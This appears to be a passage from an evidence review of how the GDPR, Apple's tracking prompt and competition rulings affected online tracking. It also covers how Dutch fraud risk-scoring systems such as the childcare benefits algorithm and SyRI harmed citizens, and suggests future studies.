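Rejecting prevents most of the extra tracking but does not remove the tracking that was already there. At these averages, a site where half of visitors accept and half reject makes about 132 tracker requests per visitor. If the site hides the reject button and acceptance rises by 22 percentage points, the average becomes 170. This shows why companies care about that button, though the estimate is rough because it combines two separate studies.

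### Tracking before and after the GDPR

Early research on the GDPR's effects was discouraging. *Clash of the Trackers* (2019) cites a study of 1,200 popular European websites that found no significant overall change in the presence of outside companies. But tracking was growing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison could hide an effect of the law.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares websites the GDPR affected with a control group. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 before the law to 22.8 afterwards on the affected sites, and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the control group. Tracking therefore increased after a law meant to restrain it, but the affected sites ended up with about four fewer trackers, or roughly 15% fewer, than if they had matched the control group's increase. This estimate assumes that both groups would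 otherwise have added the same number of trackers, which is uncertain because they started from such different levels.

Another approach is to visit the same websites from different countries, as Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) did with 525 globally popular sites in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*. They found 50.5% fewer tracker connections from EU countries than from elsewhere. Since the sites and their owners were the same, this is fairly strong evidence that the law changes what companies do. It isn't conclusive, because advertisers may also find visitors from some countries less valuable.

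Yu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the law's wording from the effect of its enforcement. European regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, while several other countries with similar consent rules had taken no major action. The researchers also measured pages before visitors answered the consent banner. A European who clicks "accept" on every site may lose much of the protection, so the protection people get depends partly on button designs that regulators have struggled to control.

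### Fewer apps and larger advertising companies

The GDPR also affected competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that sites used 15% fewer outside technology companies for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. Sites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17% and increased the relative shares of Google and Facebook. The overall changes faded by the end of 2018, though an effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

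Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and their colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Because the store serves the whole world, they had no similar store outside the law's reach for comparison. Some of the lost apps may have collected data they could not justify, and legislators wanted those gone. Others may have come from developers who could not afford legal advice, and a count of apps does not distinguish between the two.

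### Apple's prompt and its workarounds

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) withholds the iPhone's advertising identifier from apps unless the user agrees to tracking. If a shoe shop's app and a game both send the identifier to the same advertising company, that company can link a person's activity in the two apps.

European law already required consent for this kind of tracking, but apps could normally read the identifier until Apple changed its software in April 2021. The change is good evidence of what a platform's owner can add to a law. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that between 11% and 15% of users agreed to tracking soon after the change. An industry average had reached 38% by early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, but these figures come from different sources and may not count the same users.

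Companies can still track a phone without the identifier by fingerprinting it, which means combining details such as its model, language and time zone until few other phones match. Apple forbids this but cannot hide all of these details, because apps need some of them to work properly. For *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and his colleagues compared versions of 1,759 British apps from before and after the change. The average number of tracking libraries, ready-made code for sending data to other companies, stayed about the same. Nine apps obtained a shared identifier, derived from fingerprinting, from an Alibaba subsidiary's server.

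Tracking may have changed even though the number of libraries did not, since data are less useful when companies can't connect them to a person. The prompt made tracking harder, but Apple's rules against workarounds worked only to the extent that Apple enforced them.

Developers rarely replaced lost advertising income by charging for their apps. Critics had also predicted such charges, which would have hurt poorer users most. According to PPC Land, a four-year study by Kesler compared Apple's App Store with Google's Play Store and found that ATT raised the likelihood of an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. The study does not show how many developers earned less or gave up.

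### Four competition authorities

Apple's prompt protected privacy but also gave Apple an advantage over other companies. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that agreeing to the prompt did not amount to valid consent under data protection law, so publishers had to show a second one. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. Smaller publishers suffered most because they depended on data from other companies, while Apple had plenty of its own. Apple did not ask for consent before collecting data in its App Store for advertising until September 2021, five months after it had imposed the prompt on everyone else.

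| Country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | March 2025 | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy | December 2025 | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany | August 2026 | Binding commitments for seven years, without a fine or a finding of infringement |
| Poland | October 2026 | Binding commitments, including an officer to handle publishers' complaints |

None of these authorities objected to asking people for permission. France's data protection authority said that, with a small improvement, the prompt could obtain valid consent and still protect users. The Italian Competition Authority held that Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step. A better design could therefore ease the conflict between privacy and competition.

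The German commitments are a partial design specification. Apple must remove a warning hand and the word "tracking", make the wording and button order of the two prompts more similar, and give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. Publishers may combine Apple's prompt with their own. Apple maintains its original rules were lawful. ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, sees the outcome as a basis for damages claims. The commitments bind Apple only in Germany, but Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS*, expects the changes to reach nearly the whole EU.

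Regulators allege that many cookie banners steer people towards consent, and the German authority alleged that Apple's prompt steered them towards refusal. Anyone who takes informed consent seriously should object to both, but steering people towards consent does more harm. A person who refuses because of an alarming symbol can change the setting later, but data shared by mistake is hard to get back.

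### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Biased software can do much more damage when a government uses it to decide whom to investigate. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned because the tax authority had for years wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority's software gave each application a risk score meant to help find incorrect claims, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores.

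Someone had chosen Dutch citizenship as one of the risk factors. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), the Dutch data protection authority found that this could give non-citizens higher scores and considered it discriminatory. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) says the factor was dual nationality. The data protection authority treated the tax authority's records of dual nationality as a separate violation, because the tax authority had kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file long after it should have deleted them.

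A high score should have led only to a careful check. Instead, parents who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a family had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Several safeguards existed, but they did not work as people might have expected:

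| Safeguard on paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| An official checked applications with high scores | Amnesty International reported that officials did not learn why the software had chosen an application |
| Parents could object | Many waited a long time and could not see their complete files |
| Parents could go to court | Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the demand to repay everything |
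| The law restricted the use of nationality | The data protection authority reported the violations only in July 2020 |

Removing citizenship from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the families the software still selected would have faced the same ruinous demands. The software also did not select every family that was harmed. In the best-known case, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childcare agency. It is still unclear how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the rules and the officials.

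People inside the tax authority knew about the problem before the public did. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept up the pressure until an audit in 2019 and a parliamentary inquiry made the practice impossible to defend.

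### SyRI

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), drew opposition without a scandal of that size. It let public bodies combine their records to look for fraud involving benefits, taxes and employment law. It could use 17 categories of data, including people's work, debts, housing and education. Authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods, so even an unbiased model would have found suspects only there.

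The designers had taken some care over privacy. The system replaced names with codes before it compared the records, and officials identified only the people it flagged and then reviewed their cases. The law limited how long they could keep the results. But the government did not tell people that SyRI had analysed their data, and it refused to publish the risk model because fraudsters might adapt to it. In Hoepman's terms, the system hid data well but did little to inform people or to demonstrate that it obeyed the law.

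Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government stopped using the system. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state lost largely because it had made its claims impossible to verify. The court did not find that the model discriminated, because nobody outside the government could check. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes SyRI among the algorithms that organisations abandoned after outside pressure.

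A court can stop one system while others like it stay in use. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines software that helped the Dutch student finance agency choose whose grants to check. The software used simple rules to give more than 350,000 students a risk score between 2012 and 2023. It did not use nationality, but it used factors such as the type of education and how far students lived from their parents, and it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European background. The agency kept using the software for about three years after the SyRI judgment. A minister apologised in 2024.

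### Comparisons that are still missing

The Dutch government could learn more about the childcare scandal by removing citizenship from the risk model and running old applications through it again. If the model selected nearly the same families, other risk factors had probably served as proxies for citizenship, as they did with student grants. Researchers could then estimate how many families would have avoided hardship under milder repayment rules. These two analyses would help separate the harm done by the software from the harm done by the law, but they are possible only if the government has kept the model and the data.

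The new prompt in Germany offers an unusually good chance to measure how design affects consent. Researchers could compare consent rates there and in Austria before and after the change, since both countries apply the GDPR and people use the same phones. They would have to act quickly, because the comparison will fail if Apple introduces the new prompt everywhere. They should also ask people what they thought they had agreed to, because a higher consent rate could mean that the old prompt frightened people or that the new one misleads them.

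Britain may be the best place to study cookies. In February 2026 it stopped requiring consent for some low-risk uses, such as measuring visits to improve a service, while the EU still requires it. Researchers could visit the same websites from London and Dublin to see whether companies use the exemption as intended or classify more of their tracking as low-risk. Regulators could also choose at random which offending websites to warn first. If those sites improved and the others did not, the difference would be due to enforcement, because the same law would apply to all of them.

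All these studies would still miss some tracking, because researchers can see what leaves a browser or a phone but not what companies do with the data on their own servers. For example, a shop might stop contacting advertisers from its website and instead send them its customer list every night. An audit of its cookie banner would show an improvement, although customers would have no more privacy than before.
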